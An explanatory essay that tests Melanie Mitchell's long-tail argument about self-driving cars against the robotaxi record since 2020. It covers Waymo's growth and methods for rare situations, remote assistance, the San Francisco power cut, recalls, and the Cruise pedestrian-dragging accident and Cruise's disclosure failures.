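# Melanie Mitchell's long-tail argument about self-driving cars and the robotaxi record since

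## What Mitchell argued, and what it predicted

Melanie Mitchell is a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute who studies how people and machines form concepts and make analogies. She set out her doubts about current AI, including self-driving cars, for general readers in *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), and returned to them in papers and interviews over the next two years. Roughly, she argued that there are too many kinds of rare situation on the road for a car to learn them all from examples, and that a car may do something senseless when it meets one it has not learned. This is called the long-tail problem. The long tail is the whole range of these situations, which are each rare but together common enough that a car will keep meeting them. One such situation, which the designers may not have foreseen or trained for, is called an edge case.

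Waymo, Google's sister company, now runs driverless taxis in more than a dozen US cities. Whether this refutes Mitchell's long-tail argument depends on what she claimed, and her claims varied somewhat.

Much of the confusion comes from the word "self-driving", which can refer to different levels of automation. Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5. A Level 4 car needs no human driver within a set operating area, meaning the mapped streets and the conditions (weather, speed, time of day) in which its operator lets it run. A Level 5 car needs no human driver anywhere a person could drive. "Driverless" means operating on public roads with no human in the car who is responsible for driving, and a robotaxi is a driverless car that carries paying passengers. Staff elsewhere may still provide remote assistance by answering queries from the car or suggesting a path when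 its software cannot choose one.

In a December 2019 interview on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of Episode 33*), Mitchell grouped Levels 3 and 4 together as cars that usually manage but occasionally need a human to step in, and gave Tesla's and Waymo's vehicles as examples. That is wrong about Level 4, where nobody in the car has to stand ready. The error matters because Waymo's taxis are Level 4, while her argument in the interview was about Level 5, the car whose owner can sit in the back with a glass of wine and a newspaper.

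### The missed deadlines

Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, began with forecasts for the year 2020. A Guardian headline in 2015 told readers that from 2020 they would be permanent backseat drivers. Business Insider in 2016 expected 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020. Elon Musk promised in 2019 that Tesla would have over a million cars with full self-driving a year later, and several carmakers had picked 2020 as the year to bring self-driving cars to market. Mitchell, writing in mid-2021, counted all of these as failures. (They were forecasts of cars by the million, or of cars for sale. A small taxi service would not have rescued them.)

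She set them in a longer history of boom and disappointment in AI, and quoted a 1984 warning by the AI researcher Drew McDermott. He said that if autonomous vehicles "fail to roll", startups would fail, funding would disappear, and everybody would rename their research projects. Mitchell blamed the recurring overconfidence on four fallacies. People take success at a narrow task for a step towards general intelligence. They assume that what is easy for humans is easy for machines. They describe programs with human words such as "learn" and "understand", and then take those words literally. And they treat intelligence as something the brain can produce without a body.

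The assumption that tasks easy for people are also easy for machines applies most directly to driving. Making sense of a street feels effortless, so forecasters tend to leave it out of their estimates.

Still, a missed deadline is weak evidence about its cause. Expensive sensors, cautious regulators or salesmanship would also produce failed forecasts, so Mitchell's reasons for blaming the long tail have to be judged separately.

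### From examples to common sense

The cars' vision systems learn from labelled examples. As Mitchell described it to Rutt, people label each object in enormous amounts of video as a trash can, a stop sign, a pedestrian or a dog, and a neural network learns the statistical patterns that go with each label. This works when the street resembles the examples. Mitchell (2020) wrote in *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI*, a summary of a workshop she had helped to organise two years earlier, that much of the theory of machine learning requires the cases a system meets in use to come from the same statistical distribution as its training data.

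A training set is finite, so a rare event can belong to the distribution and still be missing from the sample. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, an essay on autonomous-vehicle safety, gives the example of pavement that is slippery in dry weather, which happens so seldom that nobody may have recorded it. Mitchell's own examples in the Rutt interview were a red light that stays red for five minutes and a snowman in the middle of the road. Each such situation is improbable, but there are so many of them that a car will quite probably encounter one. According to the summary in Athenarium's *Seas of ones and zeroes*, the book also argues that with millions of self-driving cars on the road, bewildering situations will arise by sheer probability.

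The idea predates Mitchell. Nautilus' *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI* (2017), which shares its title with a book by the computer scientist Hector Levesque, describes the engineering strategy of handling the most common cases first, then refining the system until it copes with, say, 99.9 percent of cases. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had also used edge cases to argue that Level 4 or Level 5 cars would not be on the streets for a very long time. His claim is bolder than Mitchell's because it includes Level 4.

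Mitchell argued that self-driving cars are prone to brittleness, her word for the unpredictable errors a system makes when it meets situations unlike its training data. In the 2021 paper she traced it to shortcut learning, where a network finds a statistical cue that gives the right answers on the training set for the wrong reasons. She gave an example in *Melanie Mitchell Takes AI Research Back to Its Roots*, a 2021 Quanta Magazine podcast interview with the mathematician Steven Strogatz. The AI company DeepMind had trained a program to play the Atari game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and it played far better than people do. When researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels, a change a human would hardly notice, the program could no longer cope, because it had learned patterns of pixels and had no concept of a paddle.

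People also meet odd situations, and they mostly get through them. Mitchell attributed this to common sense, the mostly unspoken knowledge of objects, people and causes that humans use to judge unfamiliar situations. If someone crosses the street with a dog on a leash, a driver assumes the dog will come along. A driver brakes for a cinder block but may well drive over a tumbleweed. Mitchell's *Snowmen can’t walk — but your Tesla thinks they can* (2019), an essay in the magazine Aeon, adds that a pile of glass will stay where it is as a car approaches, that a flock of birds will probably fly off, and that a child may come running after a bouncing ball. The Santa Fe Institute said in its notice of the essay that a car lacks the experience to judge which it should brake for, a snowman or a flock of birds.

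Nobody knows how to build common sense into a program. Researchers have tried to write it down as long catalogues of facts, but Mitchell objects in her Aeon essay that most of it has never been put into words and is not even conscious. Hand-written rules failed for the same reason in the expert systems of the 1980s, since the human experts relied on knowledge they did not know they had. When Mitchell wrote the essay, DARPA, the US military's research agency, was paying teams to build a program with the common sense of an 18-month-old baby. She thought they would probably produce programs that passed the agency's tests but had none of the general intelligence behind a baby's performance.

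I think the argument is good up to this point, in the sense that each step follows from something people had observed.

The next step in the argument, from "people cope by common sense" to "a car must have it too", is weak. Mitchell knew of a case where the same inference had failed. In a passage of the book quoted in TechTalks' *The AI book every thinking human should read* (2020), she recalled that many AI researchers, herself included, had believed that speech recognition would never get as good as it did without understanding language. "But we've been proven wrong," she wrote. She suspected that the last 10 percent of the language problem would need real understanding, but added that she had been wrong before. *Ten Years Away*, Kassan's review of the book, quotes a similar admission about whether the lack of humanlike understanding inevitably makes these systems brittle and unreliable: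 "No one knows the answer, and this fact should give us all pause."

### The stopping threshold and the Uber death

In the Quanta interview, Mitchell described a trade-off in engineering self-driving cars. The software can never be certain that something ahead is an obstacle, so engineers must choose how certain it has to be before the car brakes. With a high threshold, the car may hit somebody, but with a low one it keeps stopping for nothing, which drivers behind do not expect. Mitchell said that the most common accident involving self-driving cars was a human running into the back of one.

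Moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other. To reduce both, engineers need software that is better at telling obstacles from non-obstacles, which the long tail makes difficult. A parked truck should score high and an empty lane low, so the threshold matters for objects that score in between. A tumbleweed could easily fall in that range if the network was not trained on any. The network could also misclassify the tumbleweed with high confidence, and no threshold would correct that. Mitchell told Rutt that researchers have made images that look like static to a person but that a network identifies, with great confidence, as a particular object.

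Her real-world example was a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road at night. Mitchell attributed the crash to Uber having the threshold "quite high". The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigated the crash, gave a more complicated account in 2019. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and discarded her earlier track each time, so it never correctly predicted her path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Once the software detected an imminent collision, it held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in out of concern about false alarms. The Board said the probable cause was that the safety driver was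 looking at a phone instead of watching the road.

Mitchell was right that a trade-off against needless braking played a part in the crash, but she was too quick to reduce the cause to one setting. The crash is also a poor example of the long tail, because engineers who don't design for people crossing roads away from crosswalks have missed something that happens every day.

### An invented example

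How much a long tail hurts depends on its shape, and some arithmetic makes this easier to see. All the numbers here are invented.

Suppose that 10,000 kinds of odd event can happen on a region's roads, and that a car meets each kind once every 10 million miles on average. The car then meets an odd event every 1,000 miles on average. If the events happen independently and at random, the chance that a given kind has not turned up after m miles is e^(−m/M), where M is the average distance between events of that kind. After 10 million test miles this chance is e^(−1), so about 37% of the kinds remain unseen.

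Now suppose a different region with 10 million kinds of odd event, each of which a car meets once in 10 billion miles. The car still meets an odd event every 1,000 miles. But after 200 million miles of testing, it has not yet met 98% of the kinds.

| Test miles | Still unseen, of 10,000 kinds | Still unseen, of 10 million kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 37% | 99.9% |
| 100 million | 0.005% | 99% |
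| 200 million | practically none | 98% |
| 10 billion | practically none | 37% |

In a region with 10,000 kinds of odd event, driving long enough solves the problem, because after 100 million miles the company will probably have met every kind at least once. In a region with 10 million kinds, the same distance achieves almost nothing, and nearly every odd event is still of a new kind. A passenger could not tell the two regions apart, but the company could by counting repeats. In its first 10 million miles it would record about 10,000 odd events in either region. Roughly 3,700 of those would be repeats if there were 10,000 kinds, and about five if there were 10 million.

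What counts as a "kind" of situation depends on the car's software as well as on the road. If the software treats a snowman, a sofa and a fallen tree alike, as solid things to steer around, then one lesson covers all three and the tail gets much shorter. Common sense can be described as doing the same for people, by reducing millions of kinds to a few. So the dispute over more data is partly about how broadly networks generalise from what they have seen, and listing strange objects can't settle that.

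The other complication is that an unseen event may not be dangerous, so Mitchell's argument gives a reason to expect surprises but little basis for estimating how many will hurt anyone. After 200 million miles in the region with 10 million kinds of event, a car meets something new about every 1,020 miles. If one in 100 of these events ends in a crash, the car crashes every 102,000 miles from this cause alone. If only one in 100,000 does, the same tail produces a crash every 102 million miles. A car that slows down and stops whenever its software cannot make sense of the scene will turn many would-be crashes into delays, including for the traffic behind it.

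Mitchell told Rutt that self-driving cars might reduce the total number of accidents, but she doubted that this would satisfy the public. She expected people to hold the cars to a higher standard than human drivers. People can imagine why another person crashed, but a car that drives into a stopped fire engine has made a mistake no attentive human would make.

### What Mitchell committed herself to

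Mitchell's confidence varied from text to text. She was firmest about the remedy in her Aeon essay of May 2019, where she wrote that more training data or explicit rules would "probably" not be enough and that cars need common sense. In the 2020 and 2021 papers, she was more guarded and wrote that researchers were debating whether more data and more network layers would be enough, or whether something more fundamental was missing. The 2021 paper doesn't use the terms "long tail" or "edge case". In it she criticizes AI in general as brittle, and she opens with the failed forecasts about self-driving cars as an example.

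She gave no date for self-driving cars in that paper or in the Rutt interview. The closest she came was on the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Melanie Mitchell*, an interview from after the book came out, where she reluctantly guessed that human-level AI was more than a hundred years away. Combined with the claim that full autonomy needs humanlike common sense, that guess implies a very pessimistic forecast for Level 5, but only if a car needs all of human-level intelligence to get the common sense required for driving.

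In the Rutt interview, Mitchell did forecast the form that self-driving would take. She expected companies to redefine the term to mean cars that run only in restricted circumstances. The cars would stay in fully mapped parts of a city, perhaps with limits on where pedestrians could go, and would not run in certain kinds of weather. Cities would also adapt their infrastructure so that weird things happened less often. On this view, people shorten the tail by making the streets more predictable, and the cars do not have to get any better at handling surprises.

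(An aside in the Quanta interview goes further. With no human drivers or pedestrians about, Mitchell said, everything would be just fine. That sits oddly with the tumbleweed, which would still be there.)

Taken apart, her statements amount to five claims, and they can fail separately:

1. The deadlines for 2020 would pass unmet. Mitchell said so with two weeks of 2019 left, which was not much of a risk, and it came true.
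2. Rare situations are the main obstacle to self-driving cars. Evidence against this would be a record in which cost, regulation or errors in everyday traffic held the cars back more than strange events did.
3. More examples alone will not remove the obstacle. This was a "probably" in 2019 and an open question in 2021. It would be in trouble if cars trained by broadly the same methods, on more data, went on getting better at situations new to them.
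4. Full autonomy, in the sense of Level 5, needs humanlike common sense. A Level 4 service cannot refute this by itself, however large it grows, though one that kept spreading into new cities and worse weather would make it harder to believe.
5. Until then, self-driving cars will work only in mapped areas and suitable weather, on streets that people have partly adapted to them. The maps, the weather limits and the adapted streets are separate predictions, and a service that needed the maps but coped with ordinary streets and ordinary pedestrians would bear out only part of the claim.

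## How far driverless taxis have spread, and under what conditions

In October 2020, ten months after Mitchell's interview with Rutt, Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix. Little changed over the next three years. In December 2022 the company applied to run a driverless passenger service in California, according to the *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status* from the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses taxi-like services. In August 2023 the commission approved paid driverless rides in San Francisco for Waymo and General Motors' Cruise. Cruise lost its permits within months, and Waymo then grew quickly.

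| Date | Waymo's paid rides per week |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 50,000 |
| August 2024 | 100,000 |
| October 2024 | 150,000 |
| February 2025 | 200,000 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 |
| February 2026 | over 400,000 |
| March 2026 | 500,000 |
| November 2026 | "over half a million" |

Young, Duvall and Lott (2025) collected the figures up to April 2025 in *Automated Ride Hailing*, a set of slides from a US national laboratory. The February 2026 figure is from Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), and the last two are from FutureSearch's *What will Waymo or Alphabet report as the weekly paid ride figure*, a forecast that gathers Waymo's public statements.

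Waymo's weekly rides grew tenfold in 22 months, but the public figure has not changed since. FutureSearch guesses that the true number is now between 550,000 and 700,000, mainly because weekly miles rose by about half between the second quarter of 2026 and late November. That estimate may be too high, because miles can rise without rides. California publishes its own counts, and Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that Waymo's miles there rose 18% in the third quarter while its rides fell 3%. Nearly half of those miles were driven without passengers. September was still a record month in California, at about 357,000 rides a week, but that was only 8% above the April peak. One of Waymo's chief executives had promised a million rides a week by the end of 2026, and the company will almost certainly miss that target.

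Counts of the cities Waymo serves differ. Service began in Denver, San Diego and Tampa on 1 September 2026, and Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, wrote that this made 13 metropolitan areas. His own table, which he credits to Bloomberg, lists 14, so the 13 looks like a slip. He adds that the number is 15 if San José counts separately from San Francisco. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities. Waymo let people in the new cities start riding gradually, from a list of those who had signed up. Anyone could hail a car in San Diego and Tampa only from mid-October, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026).

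FutureSearch puts Waymo's service at 15 cities by late October, and at 4,488 cars and 6 million driverless miles a week in November. The June edition of Waymo's *From the road* (2026) gives a total of 220 million driverless miles through the end of March, and CleanTechnica has since reported 270 million. The increase is consistent with the 50 million miles a quarter reported in El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026).

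Young and colleagues estimate that Americans take 1.1 billion trips a day, so Waymo accounts for about one trip in 15,000. They put Uber and Lyft rides at 20 million a day, which gives Waymo about one in 280 of the rides people book through an app.

### Other operators

Most of Tesla's rides are not driverless in the sense used so far. It launched a small pilot in Austin in 2025, and in spring 2026 most of the cars there still had a safety monitor in the front passenger seat, according to TechYes' *Robotaxi remote assistance markey investigation waymo tesla*. In California it holds the same kind of permit as a limousine company. A CPUC official said in March that Tesla "is not operating an autonomous vehicle service" in the state, as Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo* reports. Amazon's Zoox carries passengers without a monitor, in a vehicle it designed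 as a robotaxi. It began charging for rides in Las Vegas in August 2026, while its San Francisco rides were still free. Platform Aeronaut, a site that compiles the CPUC's data, has about 50,000 driverless trip records for Zoox in California from April to June, when Waymo gave about 4.2 million rides. In China, Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide run robotaxis, some with nobody at the wheel. Young and colleagues listed all three among the leading firms in December 2025 but gave no ride counts.

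### What Waymo does about rare situations

Waymo does all three things a company can do about the long tail. It builds software for which fewer events are new, keeps its cars away from some unusual events, and hands others to a person.

Waymo's cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that lidar captures shapes to the millimetre, cameras read signs and the colour of traffic lights, and radar tracks speed and works through heavy rain, fog or dust. The combination shortens the long tail because lidar can measure a sofa in the road even if no network has been trained on one, and the car can steer round it without classifying it. Lidar is less help in telling Mitchell's cinder block from her tumbleweed, since the two may be about the same size.

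Detailed maps also shorten the long tail of unfamiliar situations, because the car already has the layout of an unusual junction in memory. Waymo uses the map as an input alongside the sensors, so the onboard computer is free to process whatever has changed, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign.

The third method is simulation. In an interview with the investor David George, Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov described turning one rare event from the road into thousands or tens of thousands of variations (George and Dolgov (2024), in *Building the World’s Most Trusted Driver*). Waymo also invents events that no car has encountered. The simulated traffic has to react to the car, since traffic in a replayed recording would not respond if the car swerved. Another program, which Waymo calls the Critic, searches real and simulated driving for poor behaviour. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably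 Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), engineers generate better responses to the events the Critic flags, retrain the driving software on them and test the result in simulation before it is installed in any car.

How much of the tail the fleet can learn from by driving depends on how rare the events are. At 6 million miles a week, it meets a once-in-a-million-miles event about six times a week, which is plenty to learn from. An event that happens once in 10 billion miles would come up only about once every 32 years. For events that rare, Waymo has to rely on people or programs to generate the scenario in advance, or on software that handles situations it wasn't trained on. Waymo concedes that nobody can find every edge case, and that driving without a human exposes situations that simulations simplify away.

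A vision-language model, a network trained on both images and text, is the part of the system closest to what Mitchell asked for. Waymo trains it with Google's Gemini to give it general knowledge from outside driving. In Waymo's example, the lane beside a burning vehicle may be clear, so geometry alone would let the car drive past, but the model can signal that the car should turn round or take another route. Waymo also uses it to interpret a police officer's hand signals at a crash. The model is too slow and too poor at judging space to steer, so it only supplies hints to the faster networks that do. If it works as described, it shortens the tail the same way common sense does for people, and Waymo got it from training data without writing the knowledge down. Neither post gives a figure for how often the hints help or how often they are wrong.

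Finally, a separate program checks each path the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks the ones that fail. This limits the harm when the networks respond badly to a strange event.

Waymo published this account in August 2026 to argue that better AI alone is no shortcut to driverless cars. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that "Even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate." He said that a single network going straight from sensor data to steering commands, the approach of Tesla and some newer firms, had not met Waymo's safety bar. Waymo has an obvious interest in saying so, since, as Axios points out, the standards it recommends would favour the company with the most driverless miles. But Dolgov had given a more specific version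 of the argument in March, on the podcast Cheeky Pint. He said Waymo's researchers had trained a general vision-language model to output driving paths. It drove "pretty darn well" in ordinary conditions but was still orders of magnitude short of what a driverless car needs.

Mitchell doubted that more examples alone would be enough, and Waymo agrees. They disagree about what else is needed, since Waymo's Thirumalai lists sensors, maps, checks and driverless miles. Waymo has also been replacing its many specialised modules with a few large networks, and reports that these improve with more data and computing power much as language models do.

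### Stopping and asking for help

When the software cannot determine what to do, the car may stop temporarily and send a query to a person in remote assistance. Waymo says its remote staff do not drive or continuously watch the cars, and that the software may reject their answers.

In February 2026 about 70 of these staff were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars. That is one person for every 43 cars, far too few to be secretly driving them. About half were in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The senator, Ed Markey, had asked seven companies how often remote staff step in, and none disclosed it.

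In California's data for the third quarter of 2026, Hubbard counts 161,824 stops in which remote staff helped a Waymo car, or about 4 for every 100 rides and one every 206 miles. The count doesn't measure the long tail, because a car may need help with something as ordinary as a blocked lane. It probably also omits some queries. Particle News' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for US Robotaxis, Says Humans Don’t Drive* reports that Waymo told Markey its software resolves most of its requests before a human responds. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter. It should have fallen if the cars were quickly learning to do without help, but two quarters are too few to tell.

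A power cut that hit nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025 exposed the weak point of this arrangement. Waymo's software treats a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes asks a person to confirm that the car may go, and the car waits for the reply. In a filing to the CPUC, Waymo (2026) said that at about 5 pm the requests began to come in faster than staff could answer them, and some cars sat at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, its cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help, though some had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. In more than 96% of these stops the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the others. The city's filing, published by its transport agency SFMTA, mentions three events in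 which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response.

The software had a rule for dead traffic lights, but it was rare for hundreds of cars to encounter them on the same evening. The invented example earlier assumed that unusual events happen independently, and 70 people can handle requests from thousands of cars only while that is roughly true. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in these requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer of them. These changes address blackouts, but an earthquake or an evacuation might produce a surge of some other kind of request.

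### Freeways, snow and new cities

Waymo also restricts its cars to a set operating area to avoid the long tail. Its half a million rides a week all take place inside that area, so they prove that the service works but can't show how the same car would manage on roads elsewhere.

The areas in Herger's table range from 50 square miles in Dallas and Tampa to 350 in Phoenix, and total about 1,600, roughly the size of Rhode Island. Waymo added nearly 250 more in October, according to Lambert's *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026). The permitted area is much larger. In August the CPUC (2026) responded to Waymo's request to cover more of Northern and Southern California with an approval that spans 18 counties. But Hubbard calls the resulting map "a statement of intent more than a measure of growth".

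Freeways are currently outside the service area. Dolgov told Cheeky Pint that freeways are uneventful most of the time but have their own long tail of rare events, such as grills falling onto the road and cars spinning out of control, with much worse consequences at speed. Waymo halted freeway driving for more than two months before the end of July 2026, then gradually resumed it. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after they had entered construction zones. Popa (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* that Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market.

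Paid robotaxi service is mostly untested in snow. The host of Cheeky Pint suggested to Dolgov that very snowy conditions might be among the few problems left. Dolgov replied that he saw no gaps in the core technology, though work remained on adapting and validating it. Of the 14 cities in the September table, only Denver regularly gets heavy snow, and service there opened in late summer with a few dozen cars. Rain can still stop the service too. Waymo paused rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, one of its oldest markets, on 23 November because of storms, and began gradually restarting them two days later.

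Waymo starts in a new city by mapping it. For its planned German launch, it sends cars to map the streets and test with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). Waymo announced its Tampa service in November 2025, and public rides began just over nine months later. CleanTechnica reports that groundwork has begun in Toronto, where Waymo aims to launch in 2028.

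The pace of these openings is better evidence of how the software handles unfamiliar situations than the ride count is, because every new city has streets and local habits that are new to it. By the dates Young and colleagues give, Waymo took almost five years to get from its first city to its fifth, Atlanta, in June 2025. It opened the next nine in under 15 months. Money and permits must explain some of the faster pace, but Waymo would have found it hard to expand so quickly if each city had required long training on local conditions. However, most of the nine are warm places with wide roads, and they do not include Seattle and Washington, which Young and colleagues had listed for 2026.

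## What accidents, recalls and safety studies show

### The Cruise accident

On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise hired an engineering firm, Exponent, to find the technical cause and a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to examine how the company dealt with regulators. Cruise (2024) published both reports, with parts of Exponent's blacked out.

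The robotaxi was empty and waiting at a red light, next to a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a woman started across the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She walked through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking, and she tumbled over it and landed in front of the robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did. It had started braking only a quarter of a second before it hit her, and had slowed from 19.1 mph to 18.6.

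The Cruise car ran over the woman, stopped, and set off again a twentieth of a second later. Cruise had programmed its cars to respond to a collision based on where the car was hit. The right response here was an emergency stop, but after a milder side impact the car would pull over out of traffic. To locate the impact, the software used its last tracking data, and the lidar had detected only the woman's raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore registered a side impact and looked for a place to pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane, but Cruise's map had that lane's edge mislabelled, so the car drove on at up to 7.7 mph with the woman underneath. It stopped only because one wheel was turning out of step with the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time.

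Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too, but that an alert driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without checking.

Exponent's account doesn't make clear enough whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting the woman. In their summary, the engineers wrote that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. But they also calculated that braking 0.78 seconds before contact would have avoided it completely, and the Nissan had hit her two seconds before that. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, emphasizes this lost time in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). He adds that the robotaxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would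 be gone by the time it arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

The accident was partly a long-tail event, because few drivers will ever see a pedestrian thrown into their lane from the roof of another car. But accelerating towards somebody in a crosswalk is a common error that happened to have consequences this time.

The dragging fits Mitchell's argument best. The software had tracked the woman for more than half a minute, lost her just after a car hit her, and then drove as if she had gone. Anyone with common sense assumes that a person who was there a second ago is still close by, and babies learn something like this in their first year. But Cruise could repair the fault without giving the car any such understanding. It recalled all 950 of its driverless systems, and wrote in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) that with the new software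 the car would have stayed where it was. Koopman recommends that after a collision a car wait for remote staff before it moves. Cruise's staff connected within five seconds, but by then the car was already moving. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have been too keen to clear the road because people had criticised its cars for blocking traffic. This is another form of Mitchell's trade-off about needless stops.

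According to Fortune (2023), Cruise estimated that without the update, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At Waymo's current 6 million miles a week, that rate would mean one such crash every 12 days to four months.

### What Cruise's managers caused

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. Cruise staff met state and federal regulators that day and tried to play a video that showed it, but the internet connection was poor in several meetings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise also kept giving journalists an account that left it out.

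On 24 October the state suspended Cruise's driverless permits. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists among its grounds that the cars were unsafe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension "a proverbial self-inflicted wound", and Koopman agrees that poor disclosure was arguably the main reason Cruise had to shut down its service. But because the DMV also cited unsafe cars, Cruise might have lost its permits for a while even if it had been candid.

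The penalties that followed were for Cruise's reporting. Cruise had left the dragging out of two written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, and it paid $1.5 million under NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024. Two months later it accepted a $500,000 criminal fine. The U.S. Attorney's Office for Northern California said in a notice, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, that Cruise had admitted the charge and that prosecutors would defer the case if the company kept to a three-year agreement. Quinn Emanuel had found no proof that anyone at Cruise meant to mislead regulators. However, the firm was working for Cruise, and it had interviewed 88 of the company's employees and contractors but no regulators.

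In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis. GM (2024) cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service, and expected the restructuring to save over $1 billion a year. Its announcement mentions neither the accident nor rare situations. NHTSA closed its investigation the following month, largely because Cruise's cars were off the road. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) counts 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise cars and pedestrians. Five ended in a collision and three in an injury, and the cars had taken evasive action in all five collisions.

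Cruise's troubles therefore began with a rare event, but that event can't explain the company's end, because Waymo faced the same problem of rare situations in the same city and kept its permits.

### Waymo's recalls

Waymo's clearest long-tail failure happened in Phoenix in December 2023. A tow truck was pulling a pickup that faced backwards and sat at an angle to the truck. A Waymo car misjudged where the pickup would go next and hit it, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Waymo changed the software within weeks and recalled the old version in February 2024. (The second collision shows a drawback of identical drivers. One person's mistake says little about what the next driver will do, but every car running the same software is likely to make the same mistake.)

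Its next two recalls concerned much more ordinary objects, first a telephone pole in an alley and then gates and chains across roads.

Stopped school buses are even more ordinary, and a fleet of city taxis meets them every school day. American drivers must generally stop for a bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, but in autumn 2025 Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past them. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. By early December, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, at least five of them after Waymo had updated its software. Waymo issued a recall that month, Zipper (2026) reports in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*.

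The recall did not end the problem. Koopman, who also wrote *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, cites a March 2026 Wired article about a school district that tried to help Waymo train its cars to stop for buses. According to the headline, the attempt didn't work.

Koopman speculates that the reason may be end-to-end learning, the single-network approach that Tesla uses. Engineers get sophisticated behaviour with less work, but when the network learns to do something wrong, they can struggle to find the training data that will correct it. This explanation fits Waymo only in part, because Waymo also has a separate program to block illegal manoeuvres. Either that program had no adequate rule for school buses or the car did not recognise that the rule applied.

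On 23 January 2026, a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica at drop-off time. *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* (Tangermann, 2026) notes that the child was injured and that a federal investigation followed. According to Waymo, the child ran out from behind a parked SUV, and the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo also said that, based on its model of an attentive human driver, a person would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

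That comparison starts when the child came into view, and a computer plausibly brakes sooner than a person. NHTSA, however, set out to examine whether the car had been cautious enough before then, given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. A careful driver might have been going slower than 17 mph. Children running out from behind parked cars are among the first hazards learner drivers hear about, so the event was foreseeable. Knowing to slow down before any child appears is a good example of what Mitchell means by common sense, though a programmer could also write a rule for it.

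Other incidents are harder to classify. Waymo cars got stuck in floodwater in Phoenix in September 2025, and another drove its passengers through a police stop where officers had their guns drawn. Zipper presents both as mistakes that humans would not make. This is doubtful for floods, since people drown every year after driving into floodwater. Waymo deals with bad weather partly by keeping its cars off the road. Most drivers never encounter a police stop like that one, but a fleet of Waymo's size will encounter them regularly. The San Francisco power cut was different because Waymo ran short of remote staff.

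### What counts as an edge case

Cruise's chief executive called the October accident an "edge case" and an "extremely rare event" when explaining why the rest of the fleet stayed on the road. Koopman objects to using the term as an excuse. He defines an edge case as anything missing or too rare in the training data, however common it is on the road. A heavy parka is an edge case in summer, and so is a new combination of familiar objects. For example, a person resting a hand on a stop sign is waiting to cross, but a construction worker holding a stop sign on a loose pole is directing traffic, and the car must stay put until the worker turns the sign round.

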